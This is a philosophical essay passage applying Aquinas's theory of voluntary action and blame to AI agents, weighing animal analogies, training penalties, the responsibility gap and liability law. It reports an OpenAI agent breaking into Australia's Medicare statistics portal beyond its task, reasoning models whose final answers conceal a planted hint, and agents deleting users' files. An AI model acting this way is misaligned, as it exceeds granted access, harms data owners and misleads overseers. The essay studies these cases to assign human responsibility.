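We could coin a new word instead of stretching "voluntary." In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) considers this option for "virtue." He starts from a thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power in a way that improves the agent. He imagines a program that corrects spelling from a dictionary and, through training, begins to recognize words the dictionary lacks. The program seems to meet the definition, even though its designers chose its goal.

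Aquinas's full account of virtue requires much more. Prudence, for instance, requires some grasp of human nature and its purpose, and moral virtue involves the passions. Tabaczek concludes that AI cannot have human virtues, but he proposes speaking of "artificial" or "machine" virtues. For example, he attributes "machine prudence" to a medical system that plans treatment from patient data. He recognizes that other Thomists may object that this blurs the line between the natural and the artificial. As an alternative, he suggests a separate vocabulary for AI, which would multiply categories but discourage people from thinking of machines as human.

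The adjective "artificial" does not settle whether the noun after it is meant literally, since an artificial leg bears weight as a leg does but an artificial flower never produces seeds. Tabaczek says that someone would have to define each machine virtue carefully and explain how it relates to the human one. "Machine voluntariness" would need the same work, and without it the phrase could be read as either an analogy or a metaphor.

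De Haan's *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* discusses animals rather than machines, but it shows how such work might proceed. In his approach, which he calls "critical anthropocentrism," we take our psychological words from human behaviour and extend them to other beings by analogy, metaphor and technical terms, watching for where they stop fitting. We easily recognize anger in a dog, whose way of life is like ours, but may struggle to tell an angry fish from a contented one. AI agents have a way of life even less like ours than a fish's, yet their sentences are far more like ours than anything a dog does. An approach that starts from the behaviour of living bodies therefore needs particular care with AI, because the resemblance is strongest in the one kind of behaviour that developers trained on human examples.

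De Haan also presumes that competence in language requires something like the rational agency Aquinas describes. This was a fairly safe assumption when he was comparing people with apes and crows. Applied to language models, it implies that either they have something like this agency or their fluency is not competence in his sense. It doesn't settle which, and it rules out the possibility that they are competent in language without such agency.

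He does point out Aquinas's helpful habit of giving similar powers different names in different beings, such as the estimative power in sheep and the cogitative power in humans. We could likewise use a separate name for what AI agents do, to mark the difference without denying the likeness. People could later recognize a true analogy if the evidence supported one.

At present a new name seems the best option. "Imperfectly voluntary" suggests that an AI agent, like a sheep, apprehends its end and goes to it without deliberating. The table suggests instead that the agent already produces something that looks like deliberation, and that it most clearly lacks the living body and the feelings that give a sheep a reason to run. A new name would not explain how a system can pursue a goal without them, but it would keep the comparison with animals from hiding that question.

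## Can an imperfectly voluntary agent deserve praise or blame?

Users call AI systems honest, lazy or deceptive, although no one has settled whether the systems act voluntarily. If they mean these words morally, they assume that the systems can deserve praise or blame. Aquinas thought that animals act voluntarily but denied that they can deserve either. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* he says only that praise and blame follow the perfect voluntary act, which animals lack, and he gives his reason fifteen questions later.

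### Imputing an act to its agent

In *Whether a human action deserves praise or blame* (I-II q. 21 a. 2), Aquinas says that to praise or blame is "to impute to someone the malice or goodness of his action". We can impute an act to an agent only when it is in his power, so that he has dominion over it. People have this dominion through the will.

Aquinas distinguishes evil, sin and blame, each narrower than the one before. Sin here means any departure from the order to an end, so it can occur where nobody has done wrong. A grammarian who writes badly sins in this sense, and so does nature when a calf is born lame. But nature had only one course open to it, so we cannot blame it. Evil, sin and blame coincide only in voluntary actions, by which he evidently means the fully voluntary actions of people. It follows that we can call an animal's act bad without blaming the animal, as when a sheepdog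 fails at its work by biting a lamb.

Aquinas gives the same reason in *God's Providence* (I q. 22), where he explains why St Paul wrote that God is not concerned about oxen. He thinks God does provide for each ox. But rational creatures have dominion over their acts through free choice, so God imputes guilt and merit to them and punishes or rewards them. *De veritate* contrasts this with the order among animals, in which the strong eat the weak without regard to merit. When a lion kills an ass, the lion does no wrong, and the death serves the lion rather than punishing the ass for anything it did.

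### Could an animal deserve a little blame?

Aquinas grants animals imperfect voluntariness and imperfect enjoyment but not an imperfect share of blame, even though he thinks guilt comes in degrees. In *Whether the judicial precepts were suitably framed* (I-II q. 105 a. 2), on the laws of Moses, he ranks cases of the same deed by how the agent came to do it. Someone who acts wholly against his will is excused. Someone who acts from passion is less guilty than someone who acts from deliberate malice, and someone who persists out of stubbornness is the most guilty. Someone who acts in ignorance of a fact is still partly guilty if he was careless about finding it out.

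An animal always acts from passion, but it is not an extreme case of diminished guilt, because it has no power of resistance for the passion to weaken. In his reply on weakness in question 21, Aquinas says that a person's weakness does not remove his guilt, because the weakness is subject to his power. Passion makes resistance harder for him, and he is less guilty to that extent. Aquinas does say that passion diminishes the sin of a man who sinned "in any way voluntarily", and an animal's act is in some way voluntary. But that passage is about people, and in the same article he does not dispute an objector's premise that dumb animals cannot commit a fault.

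For Aquinas, a voluntary act requires only some knowledge of the end, which an animal has, but an animal cannot be blamed, because it has no dominion over its acts. Its "conditional freedom" does not make it blameworthy, because it does not control how it judges.

This argument depends on the claim that animals have no dominion over their acts at all. Children, whom Aristotle classed with animals, give some reason to doubt it. Parents blame a five-year-old a little and a ten-year-old more, which suggests that dominion develops gradually. If so, an ape that can allow for its own guess being wrong might have a little dominion too. Aquinas would answer that a child already has reason and is learning to use it, whereas an ape lacks it. Someone who doubts that reason is all or nothing also has good grounds for doubting that blame must be.

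### Cursed mountains and a stoned ox

In several places in the Bible, someone seems to blame a thing that lacks reason. David curses the mountains of Gilboa, Job curses the day of his birth, and Jesus curses a fig tree. In *Question 76. Cursing*, Aquinas replies that blessing and cursing properly apply only to rational creatures, because good and evil happen to other things only in relation to the people for whose sake they exist. The earth that God curses in Genesis serves human needs, so its barrenness punishes Adam. The fig tree stands for Judea, and Job's day is the time that contained his sorrows. Aquinas concludes that cursing such things in themselves is "idle and vain".

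The ox that gores someone to death is harder to explain, because the law of Moses orders people to stone it, and stoning is a punishment. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, the objector argues that animals must have free choice, since punishment is due only to those who have it. Aquinas replies that the law punishes animals for the effect on people. The punishment deprives the owner of his property, frightens others by its harshness, and teaches through its symbolism. In question 105 he again says that the ox's death punishes an owner who failed to guard it, though the owner's liability is a separate matter. He adds that people may kill the ox out of detestation for the deed, and to spare others the horror of seeing the animal. The two explanations differ over whether the killing should frighten people or relieve them, but Aquinas doesn't say in either that the ox deserves to die.

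Another law in the same article makes this reading easier to accept. When people found a murdered man and did not know the killer, the elders of the nearest city had to take a heifer to a barren valley and strike off its head. Nobody thought the heifer was the murderer. Aquinas, following Maimonides, says the ceremony helped to uncover the killer, since the townspeople would want to avoid losing the heifer and the use of the land. So a law can require people to kill an animal without blaming it.

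### The sow of Savigny

Medieval courts went further than the law of Moses and put animals on trial. *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) examines a case from January 1457 at Savigny-sur-Étang in Burgundy. People had found a sow and her six piglets covered in the blood of a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, and eating from his body. The court had a judge, a prosecutor and named witnesses, and it sentenced the sow to hang upside down until she died. Nobody could prove that the piglets had also eaten from the boy. The court offered to return them to their owner if he vouched for their future conduct. He refused, so it gave them to the lady of Savigny.

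Scholars have collected more than 200 proceedings against animals in premodern Europe, over a quarter of them involving pigs. Gins uses the word "trial" cautiously because the records do not always show that one preceded the punishment. Some proceedings were criminal and others were held by the Church, which in 1487 pronounced an anathema on the snails of Autun for ravaging the crops. Aquinas, who had died two centuries earlier, counted an anathema as a kind of curse. By his reasoning, this one could make sense only for the sake of the people who needed the crops.

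Historians disagree about what the courts thought they were doing. Dinzelbacher (2002), in *Animal Trials*, points out that intellectuals and common people alike found the trials perfectly reasonable. According to Gins, he takes the trials as a sign that people tended to see less distance between humans and animals. Gins thinks the trials reaffirmed that distance. On this view, a medieval court could treat a pig as a criminal without thinking it was a person, and by punishing the pig the community restored the order that the pig had upset. University of Groningen's *Bij de beesten af* (2022) gives the same interpretation, quoting the remark that medieval people "knew that animals had no idea of what was discussed in court", but it is not independent support, since Gins works at Groningen.

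The treatment of the piglets can support either side. The court weighed the evidence against them separately, as it might have done with human accomplices. But it then asked what they would do next and who would be responsible for them, as one would with dangerous livestock. Gins also lists motives scholars have proposed for the trials, including biblical precedent, deterrence, removing a threat, helping a community to cope, compensation and retribution. Of these, only retribution requires believing that the animal deserved its punishment. Aquinas had already used several of the others to explain the ox.

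### The good horse, the bad dog and the dangerous wolf

In his discussion of cursing, Aquinas says that one may lawfully wish evil on a wrongdoer either because it is just, as when a judge passes sentence, or because it is useful, so that the wrongdoer may reform or at least stop harming others. Both reasons apply to people, but if Aquinas is right about dominion, only usefulness can justify what people do to an animal that has done harm. Much of what looks like blaming an animal would then be correcting it or making it harmless.

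A shepherd shoots a wolf that has been killing his sheep because it is likely to kill more, whether or not it is guilty. He would block off a crumbling bridge for much the same reason. Correcting a dog is also meant to change what happens later, but it works through the dog's memory and fear. In *De veritate* an objector argues that responding to commands, favours and threats is a sign of free choice in people, and that animals respond to them too. Aquinas accepts that animals respond, but replies that a person given the same order under the same threat can consider whether he ought to obey, and refuse.

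When we tell a person "You should have known better," we are therefore asking him to judge his own judgment, which we don't ask of a dog when we scold it. Rebuking a person can also make sense when it can't correct his future behavior, as when he is dying, whereas nobody would scold a dying dog for something it had done.

Praise divides in the same way. A rider who calls a horse good means that it runs well, keeps its nerve and carries him safely. These qualities really do belong to the horse, but he does not give it credit for them as he would credit a timid friend for learning to be brave. Patting the horse afterwards may also teach it to do the same again, just as correcting a dog may teach it not to repeat what it did.

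*Approaching Other Animals with Caution* gives animals a little more than this. De Haan observes that trained dogs, horses and dolphins can obey and disobey, and can misbehave by acting against a routine or rule that we rightly expect them to follow. They lack mastery of themselves, so they are not responsible in the strict sense, but he says we do hold them accountable.

The difference between a wolf that kills a lamb and a sheepdog that does the same supports De Haan's view. Unlike the wolf, the dog has broken a rule it learned, and its owner has reason to be disappointed as well as alarmed. But a dog that does not grasp the rule as a rule cannot consider whether it is fair or whether this case was an exception, and it cannot give an account of itself in any ordinary sense. De Haan's "accountability" seems to mean correction governed by a standard, which is more than conditioning an animal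 to do whatever one likes and less than blame. The word is useful as long as nobody infers guilt from it.

### What a penalty is in training

In reinforcement learning, a reward or penalty is a score that the training program uses to adjust a network's weights. The network that acts usually never receives this score as an input, although developers speak of rewarding and penalizing an AI system, words that suggest training a dog.

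A penalty of this kind is not a punishment in Aquinas's sense, because nobody needs to suppose that the system deserved it. It also differs from hitting a dog to correct it, which changes the dog's behaviour through what the dog perceives, remembers and fears. A training program changes the network directly, whether or not the network registers the change. In this respect a penalty is more like an editor's correction to a manuscript.

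A dog doesn't know about the changes in its nerves either, but it feels the blow, and Aquinas's explanation of how training works depends on the fear that follows. Anyone who calls a training penalty a punishment, or objects to it as cruel, would first have to show that the AI system undergoes something comparable.

Telling an AI agent during a task that it has made a mistake is closer to correcting a dog, because the rebuke works through what the agent takes in. If a user writes that the agent changed the wrong file and must not do it again, its later steps will often reflect this. The effect generally lasts only while those words remain in the text the model is processing, unless other software saves them for later. An apology from the agent is weak evidence that it has judged its own conduct, since a model may apologize just as readily for mistakes it did not make.

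### Honest and deceptive models

Calling a model honest can be the same kind of remark as calling a horse good. It then means that the model's statements are generally accurate, or that it usually indicates when it lacks an answer. Such praise helps people decide which systems to rely on, but it leaves open whether the model deserves credit for being reliable. Tabaczek's proposal to speak of "machine" virtues would make this explicit.

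"Deceptive" is a more difficult word. A plover misleads a fox when it drags its wing as if broken and so draws the fox away from the nest, but nobody thinks the plover is a liar. We can likewise call a model's answers misleading if they regularly cause false beliefs. Young found that reasoning models mentioned a planted hint far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. That is a good reason to call those answers misleading in this sense, but it doesn't show that the models meant to hide anything.

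Aquinas's remarks on craftsmen in question 21 help show what else the moral charge would require. A craftsman who tries to make a good thing and makes a bad one has failed in his craft, and people blame him as a craftsman. If he makes a bad thing on purpose to deceive a buyer, they blame him as a man, because he has departed from the end of human life as a whole. Aquinas adds Aristotle's remark that a person who errs on purpose is preferable in matters of art but worse in morals. A grammarian who deliberately misspells a word, for example, still knows how to spell it.

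A false answer from a model may be a failure of the first sort, an error in work that its training aimed to get right. If researchers showed that the model represented the correct answer but gave another, they would rule out simple ignorance and show that the model was more capable than its answer suggested. Users would then have reason to trust it less. But a plover that acts injured also misleads the fox about its condition. To blame the model as people blame the dishonest craftsman, we would have to know that it gave its answer in order to deceive someone, and that it could have judged that it should not.

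### When could an AI system deserve blame?

Some philosophers think that an AI system might one day meet such a standard. List holds that machines could have free will but that moral responsibility requires more, and Fleig-Goldstein looks for commitments to norms in a system's behaviour. The general argument is that we hold people responsible because they can understand a norm, weigh it against what they want, and change their conduct when criticism is justified. If a machine could do all this, the fact that it is a machine would be a poor reason to excuse it.

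Aquinas accepts part of this argument. He ties blame to dominion over one's acts, and nothing in question 21 restricts dominion to creatures with bodies. In *Question 76. Cursing* he says that the devil's nature is good but that his guilt deserves to be cursed, and he thought that the devil had no body. He would still reject the conclusion because he denies that a machine could have an intellect or a will.

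Evidence of dominion would have to show that the system can review its own judgment and that the review affects what it does. Good conduct alone would not be enough. Scholars disagree about whether the system must also have been able to act otherwise. Andrews, in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*, argues that Aquinas's theory of free will is compatibilist, meaning that an act can be both free and determined, but that it still requires alternative possibilities for a certain kind of responsibility. If Andrews is right, determinism would not rule out every kind of responsibility for a program, though it might rule out that one.

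An agent must also last long enough to be blamed. In *De veritate*, Aquinas says that spiritual creatures, including human beings because of their souls, are incorruptible as individuals, and that reward and punishment therefore belong to them as individuals. But in the passage from the *Summa contra Gentiles* translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, he ranks creatures without dominion as instruments, and people care for an instrument for the sake of whoever uses it.

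Thousands of copies of a model may be running when one of them deletes a user's files. It is unclear whether the fault belongs to that copy, which may stop running within the hour, or to the weights that all the copies share. If the developers retrain the weights, the new model may be no more guilty of the deletion than a son is of his father's crimes. A person also changes over time, but he has one body and one set of memories, and others can find him. This obstacle to blame is practical rather than one of principle, because someone could build an AI system with a single continuous history.

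Punishment would also require that the system be able to undergo good and evil, because Aquinas says that we can properly curse only things that can. Shutting down a system with nothing to lose would remove a danger, but calling it a penalty would be as pointless as cursing a mountain. That alone would not prevent us from blaming the system, since we can impute an act to someone we cannot punish.

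On Aquinas's scheme, a system that passed these tests would have a will and be fully answerable for what it did, not just partly to blame. It might have fewer excuses than a person, since without a sensitive appetite it could not plead that passion had overcome it. It could still plead ignorance, and we would then have to ask, as Aquinas asks of people, whether it could and should have known.

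## Who answers for what an AI system does if its acts are like an animal's?

When a horse kicks a passer-by, people don't think the horse is guilty, but they still ask who owned it, who was riding it and whether either of them knew that it kicked. If AI systems, like animals, have no mastery of their acts, the same questions arise about the people behind them. Developers train a system, deployers build it into a product or put it to work in an organisation, and users give it tasks, though one company may do all three.

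### The helmsman's two conditions

In the third article of *Of The Voluntary And The Involuntary*, Aquinas explains how something can be voluntary without any act. He says one thing can come from another directly, as heating comes from heat, or indirectly, because the other failed to act. We attribute the sinking of a ship to the helmsman because he stopped steering, but only if he could have steered and should have, meaning someone had entrusted the helm to him.

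The helmsman can be at fault without having decided anything. Aquinas says that an omission can be voluntary without any act, even an inner one, and that failing to consider something is voluntary when it is time to consider it. So a company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody there thought of a risk, if thinking of it was somebody's job.

Suppose that an AI agent, asked to tidy a shop's customer records, deletes half of them. The developer may have seen in tests that the agent sometimes deletes files without asking. The firm that sold the agent as an office assistant could have made it ask for confirmation, and the shop could have kept a copy of its records. All three could have prevented the loss, and each probably should have done its part. Under Aquinas's conditions, a shop assistant who typed a sensible request and had no way to limit the agent's access is not responsible, because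 the assistant could not control what the agent did. Nor is a researcher who published a training method that the developer later used, because the researcher was never in charge of the agent.

Whether someone could have acted is usually a question of fact, but whether they ought to have acted depends on who has which duties. A ship's owner gives the duty of steering to a helmsman. Few contracts or laws yet assign a similar duty for AI systems, so people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who was responsible.

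### Consequences that nobody intended

In a later article of the same part of the *Summa* (I-II q. 20 a. 5), Aquinas asks whether an act's consequences make it better or worse. He says foreseen consequences do, because someone who sees that many evils may follow and goes ahead anyway shows a more disordered will. Unforeseen consequences also count if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if they follow by accident and seldom. Aquinas mentions a man who gives alms to a beggar, and says the gift is no worse if the beggar uses the money to sin.

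Aquinas cannot mean that every foreseen harm makes an act wrong, since he allows a man to defend himself with force that kills the attacker, provided he uses no more force than he needs. A railway company knows that its trains will sometimes kill people, but running them is wrong only if the good is not proportionate to the harm or the company has not taken care. In his article on accidental killing (II-II q. 64 a. 8), Aquinas says that a man who causes a death while doing something lawful is innocent if he took due care, but not otherwise.

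These rules excuse a developer when a customer misuses the system in some rare way, but not when the developer never tested for an ordinary fault. They don't require anyone to predict the particular harm. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a market is responsible if it bites someone, even though he didn't know whom it would bite.

### The archer, the owner and the superior

How much the people behind a system answer for depends on what they are compared to. Aquinas's own examples supply three possibilities.

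An archer answers for everything the arrow does, because the arrow contributes nothing except its flight. If the arrow goes astray because it was badly made, the fletcher bears some of the responsibility. For an AI system, the user is the archer and the developer is the fletcher. This model suits software that carries out fixed instructions, but it fits an AI agent badly. A user who asks for a summary of public statistics chooses the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, so something may go wrong even if the request was faultless.

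An owner does not direct each movement of his animal. His ox may gore someone because something provoked it, even while he is asleep. He answers for how he kept the ox, and much depends on what he knew of its temper. A deployer's position is closer to this, since he decides where an AI agent may go and what it may touch. But an owner who sets his dog on someone directs the attack, as an archer directs an arrow, and answers for it in the same way.

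A superior shares responsibility with a free subordinate. A manager who orders a fraud is guilty of it, and so is the clerk who carries it out. If the clerk commits a fraud that the manager never ordered, the manager may be guilty only of poor supervision, or of nothing. Aquinas writes in his article on restitution (II-II q. 62 a. 7) that when several people have taken part in a theft, the one who commanded it must repay first, then the one who carried it out, and then the others. Someone who failed to prevent it also owes restitution if preventing it was his duty, as it is for a public official.

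Only the third model reduces human responsibility because of what the other agent decided. It therefore applies only if the AI system can share the blame, which would require a mastery of its acts that no one has shown any system to have.

The comparison with an animal's owner needs adjusting for developers. A developer trained the system and chose what its training would reward, whereas a farmer did not give his ox its horns or temper. The nearest comparison is someone who breeds and trains dogs for sale, but he can blame some of what goes wrong on the breed, which a developer cannot do.

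In the developer's defence, training can produce a tendency that nobody wanted, like that of the game-playing agent that ran past the coin. But a breeder can find out that a litter is savage before he sells the puppies, and a developer has better means of checking, because he can run the same system through thousands of trials and stop it whenever he likes. He also learns more from each accident, because when one copy of a model breaks into a computer he learns something about every copy, whereas the owner of an ox that gores a man learns only about that ox.

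### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do. People are responsible for what they know and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for faults in its design, and the operator answers for using it against instructions. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour while it is working, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them.

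Kirby and Danks (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, illustrate the responsibility gap with a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on the way to pick up a passenger. The designers often could not have predicted exactly what the taxi would do. The taxi itself almost certainly lacks abilities that moral agents need, such as shaping its own values. So it seems no one is responsible.

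Aquinas would reject part of this argument, because he doesn't require anyone to have predicted the exact event. The developers of a self-driving taxi know that it will meet people on crossings, including oddly painted ones. If they did not test for that, the accident follows from the kind of thing they did. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while in use. A typical language model does not, so its developers can examine the same system that people will use, although they can't test it in every situation.

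The gap also seems wider than it is when people combine two of the models, treating the taxi as a free subordinate to reduce the maker's share of responsibility, then as an animal to excuse the taxi. Someone who uses the animal model throughout has no grounds for reducing the maker's share.

Some harm will remain for which nobody deserves blame, because everyone took reasonable care and something very unlikely happened. Aquinas accepted this in the case of an archer who kills a passer-by. Horses and steam boilers caused such harm long before machines could learn. The injured person may still have a claim to compensation.

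Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that an AI system is better understood as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims contest what to do. We can then ask whether the process was legitimate and whether its results were right. This is useful when hundreds of people have each made a small decision about a system and none of them decided what it would be like. But a process cannot pay compensation or resign, so someone still has to answer for how it went.

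### God, creatures and makers

Kirby and Danks propose to fill the gap with medieval ideas. Theologians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries asked how people could be responsible if an all-knowing God had made them and knew what they would do. According to Kirby and Danks, these thinkers assigned responsibility by what the intellect and the will each contribute. You use your intellect to judge that you should take an umbrella, and your will to pick the red one over the blue one. Kirby and Danks suggest that developers supply an AI system's "intellect", its methods of learning and its range of responses, while the system seems to have a "will" that selects among them. If the developers wrote an explicit rule for crossings, they are responsible for what the taxi does there. If the taxi meets a crossing they never provided for and does something unexpected, the taxi is responsible. Kirby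 and Danks disagree with each other about what should follow from that, such as whether the company has to pay.

This division seems to confuse being unexpected with being free. A horse may shy at something its rider never thought of without choosing to throw him. The division is also hard to reconcile with their own remark that such taxis almost certainly lack what a moral agent needs. It is worrying in practice too, because the less a developer prepared for, the more of the taxi's behaviour would count as the taxi's own.

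The medieval debate itself may be more helpful than this adaptation of it. It concerned how God and a creature can both cause one thing, and there were several answers:

- The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) held that when cotton touches fire and burns, God does the burning and the fire does nothing.
- Aquinas held that God and the creature each produce the whole effect in different ways, as a craftsman and his tool both produce the whole of a bench.
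- Duns Scotus thought that God and the human will could be partial causes that work together.
- Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican of the early fourteenth century, held that God gives creatures their powers and keeps them in being, but does not act directly in what they do.

The same positions appear in secular arguments about AI. Someone who says that a program only does what its programmers told it to do is close to al-Ghazali, with the programmer in God's place. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and then has no more to do with it resembles Durandus's God. A company that runs the model on its own computers, watches what it does and can stop it at any moment is more like Aquinas's God. On this last view, even if the system's own processing produced the whole of an act, the maker's part in it is not reduced.

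Aquinas then asks whether God is responsible for sin, since God could give everyone the help they need to avoid it and does not (I-II q. 79 a. 1). Returning to the example of the helmsman, he replies that we blame a helmsman for a wreck only if he stopped steering when he was able and required to steer, and that God is not required to give this help. In the next article he adds that God causes the movement in a sinful act but not the fault in it, just as a lame man's power to move causes his walking while his crooked leg causes the limp.

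Neither defence is available to a developer. Developers are bound, because they owe other people ordinary care. A developer who trained the system also caused the defect that Aquinas compares to a crooked leg. Aquinas can trace the fault to a free creature that turned away from what God gave it. If an AI system lacks mastery of its acts, the fault lies with the people who made or used it, unless what happened was an accident that nobody could have been expected to prevent.

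### Does it depend on the developers' character?

Mullins (2025), in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, draws a conclusion about these people from the comparison with animals. Skynet is the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Mullins, a Thomist, holds that machines could be dangerous without self-awareness, though some writers dismiss the danger because machines have none. He agrees that machines can never be self-aware because, in his view, a person receives rationality by sharing in God's being, so it cannot emerge from matter, however complex.

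Mullins imagines a planet where snakes have acquired abilities that biologists have found in other animals. They post lookouts, divide up work, recognise particular humans and drive their prey into dead-end canyons, and they have killed off the human population. The snakes have no reason or conscience, only sensory appetites and what they have learned. He argues that machines with sensors and learning algorithms could come to behave in much the same way, so a machine can be very dangerous without being rational.

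The thought experiment shows that an agent can be dangerous without being rational, but it doesn't show that AI systems are likely to become predators. Snakes hunt because they have to eat, and Mullins has to suppose that something in a machine would drive it as hunger drives a snake. He does point to faults that researchers have already observed, such as goal drift and systems that pursue badly specified goals.

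Mullins's further argument does not depend on how likely the disaster is. In people, virtues such as justice can govern appetite from within, but animals have no such inner guidance. In an AI system, he says, any such guidance depends on the programming and on the developers' ethical formation. He concludes that policy makers and developers need to acquire the virtue of justice, a settled care and respect for other people, and that monitoring and law must support it.

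This fits Aquinas's account of animals well. A shepherd needs good judgment about his dog because the dog cannot question its own judgment. But good character is not enough. A just developer may still not know that a system has a dangerous tendency, and Aquinas's rule about negligence would require him to find out. The public also cannot easily see whether a company's staff are just, so people who have to rely on them have reason to want inspections and penalties, which Mullins puts second.

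### From the goring ox to product liability

The law on goring oxen in Exodus 21 treats the owner separately from the ox. If an ox kills someone, people must stone it, but its owner goes free. If the ox had gored before, and the owner had been warned but had not kept it in, he too must die unless he pays whatever ransom the victim's side sets. When one man's ox kills another's, the two owners sell the live ox and split both the money and the dead ox. But if the owner of the ox that killed knew that it gored, he must give an ox for an ox. In the same chapter, a man who digs a pit and leaves it open must pay for an animal that falls in.

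These rules already treat punishment and loss differently. An owner deserves punishment only if he had a warning, but when an ox gores another ox for the first time, the two innocent owners split the loss.

Modern law can still hold an animal's keeper liable without fault. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, whoever keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, has to pay for the damage it does, however careful he was. The keeper of a tame animal is liable without fault only if he knew it had a dangerous characteristic that is unusual in its kind or appears only at particular times. In 2003 the House of Lords applied this rule to the owners of horses that had panicked, escaped and caused a car accident, although the owners had not been negligent. The French civil code makes either the owner or the person using the animal at the time liable. That rule would be easy to apply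 to AI, where one company may own a system and another may use it.

Liability without fault helps with the responsibility gap. Matthias's argument shows at most that nobody deserves blame, not that the injured person should bear the loss when somebody else profits from the machine.

The European Union has extended this approach to software. Its new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. The new law counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers, among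 other things, the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use for their work. They cannot claim for a breach of privacy alone. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. Aquinas likewise excuses ignorance that no one could have overcome. The defence brings back part of the gap that strict liability was meant to close.

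Other harms fall under ordinary national law, where the claimant usually has to show fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Courts can often manage without special rules. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

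In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress among ten weaknesses in Britain's AI safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee asked for a clear liability regime and a new regulator.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In one recent case, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent had already tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the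 agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI had made the agent, was running it and had given it the task, so responsibility did not have to be divided between developer, deployer and user. Nobody had asked the agent to break in. It did so while pursuing an innocent goal, much as a dog sent to fetch a ball may go through a neighbour's hedge.

By Aquinas's rules, OpenAI answers for the breach if it could and should have prevented it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. This suggests that OpenAI could have done more in June, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called the incident accidental, and Aquinas excuses consequences that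 are accidental and rare. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did what their users had not intended. OpenAI's act is better described as running agents on this scale with access to the internet than as any single run, because the company decided on the practice and not on each run. A hundred incidents in billions of runs is rare for a single run, but such incidents are among the normal results of the practice.

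The delay that followed is easier to judge. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough". Dai quotes three conditions for holding an agent responsible, from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book on group agents. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge it, and control which option it takes. OpenAI as an organisation met all three in August, so we can hold it responsible for the delay without a theory of machine agency.

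The government also had a duty to protect the portal. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. An agency that leaves a weakness in its portal has been careless with other people's information, but that does not excuse whoever gets in.

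So far OpenAI has mainly apologized for the breach. Kwon flew to Sydney and opened his evidence with an apology, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports, though Sam Altman, who heads the company, declined to appear. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page from a news aggregator. The same page states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the company had escaped charges because the agent broke no law. European product liability rules would not have covered the breach even if they had applied in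 Australia, since OpenAI had not released the agent and no individual had suffered the kind of damage they cover.

People could easily identify the responsible company, and it admitted that it had fallen short, but no law attached any consequence to that failure. The gap in this case was therefore different from the one Matthias described.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, though it has not released the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of them, a possible new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is very close to Aquinas's rule that a helmsman answers for a shipwreck he could and should have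 prevented, and it applies whether or not the model acted voluntarily. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Aquinas would reject that excuse only if they could and should have known.

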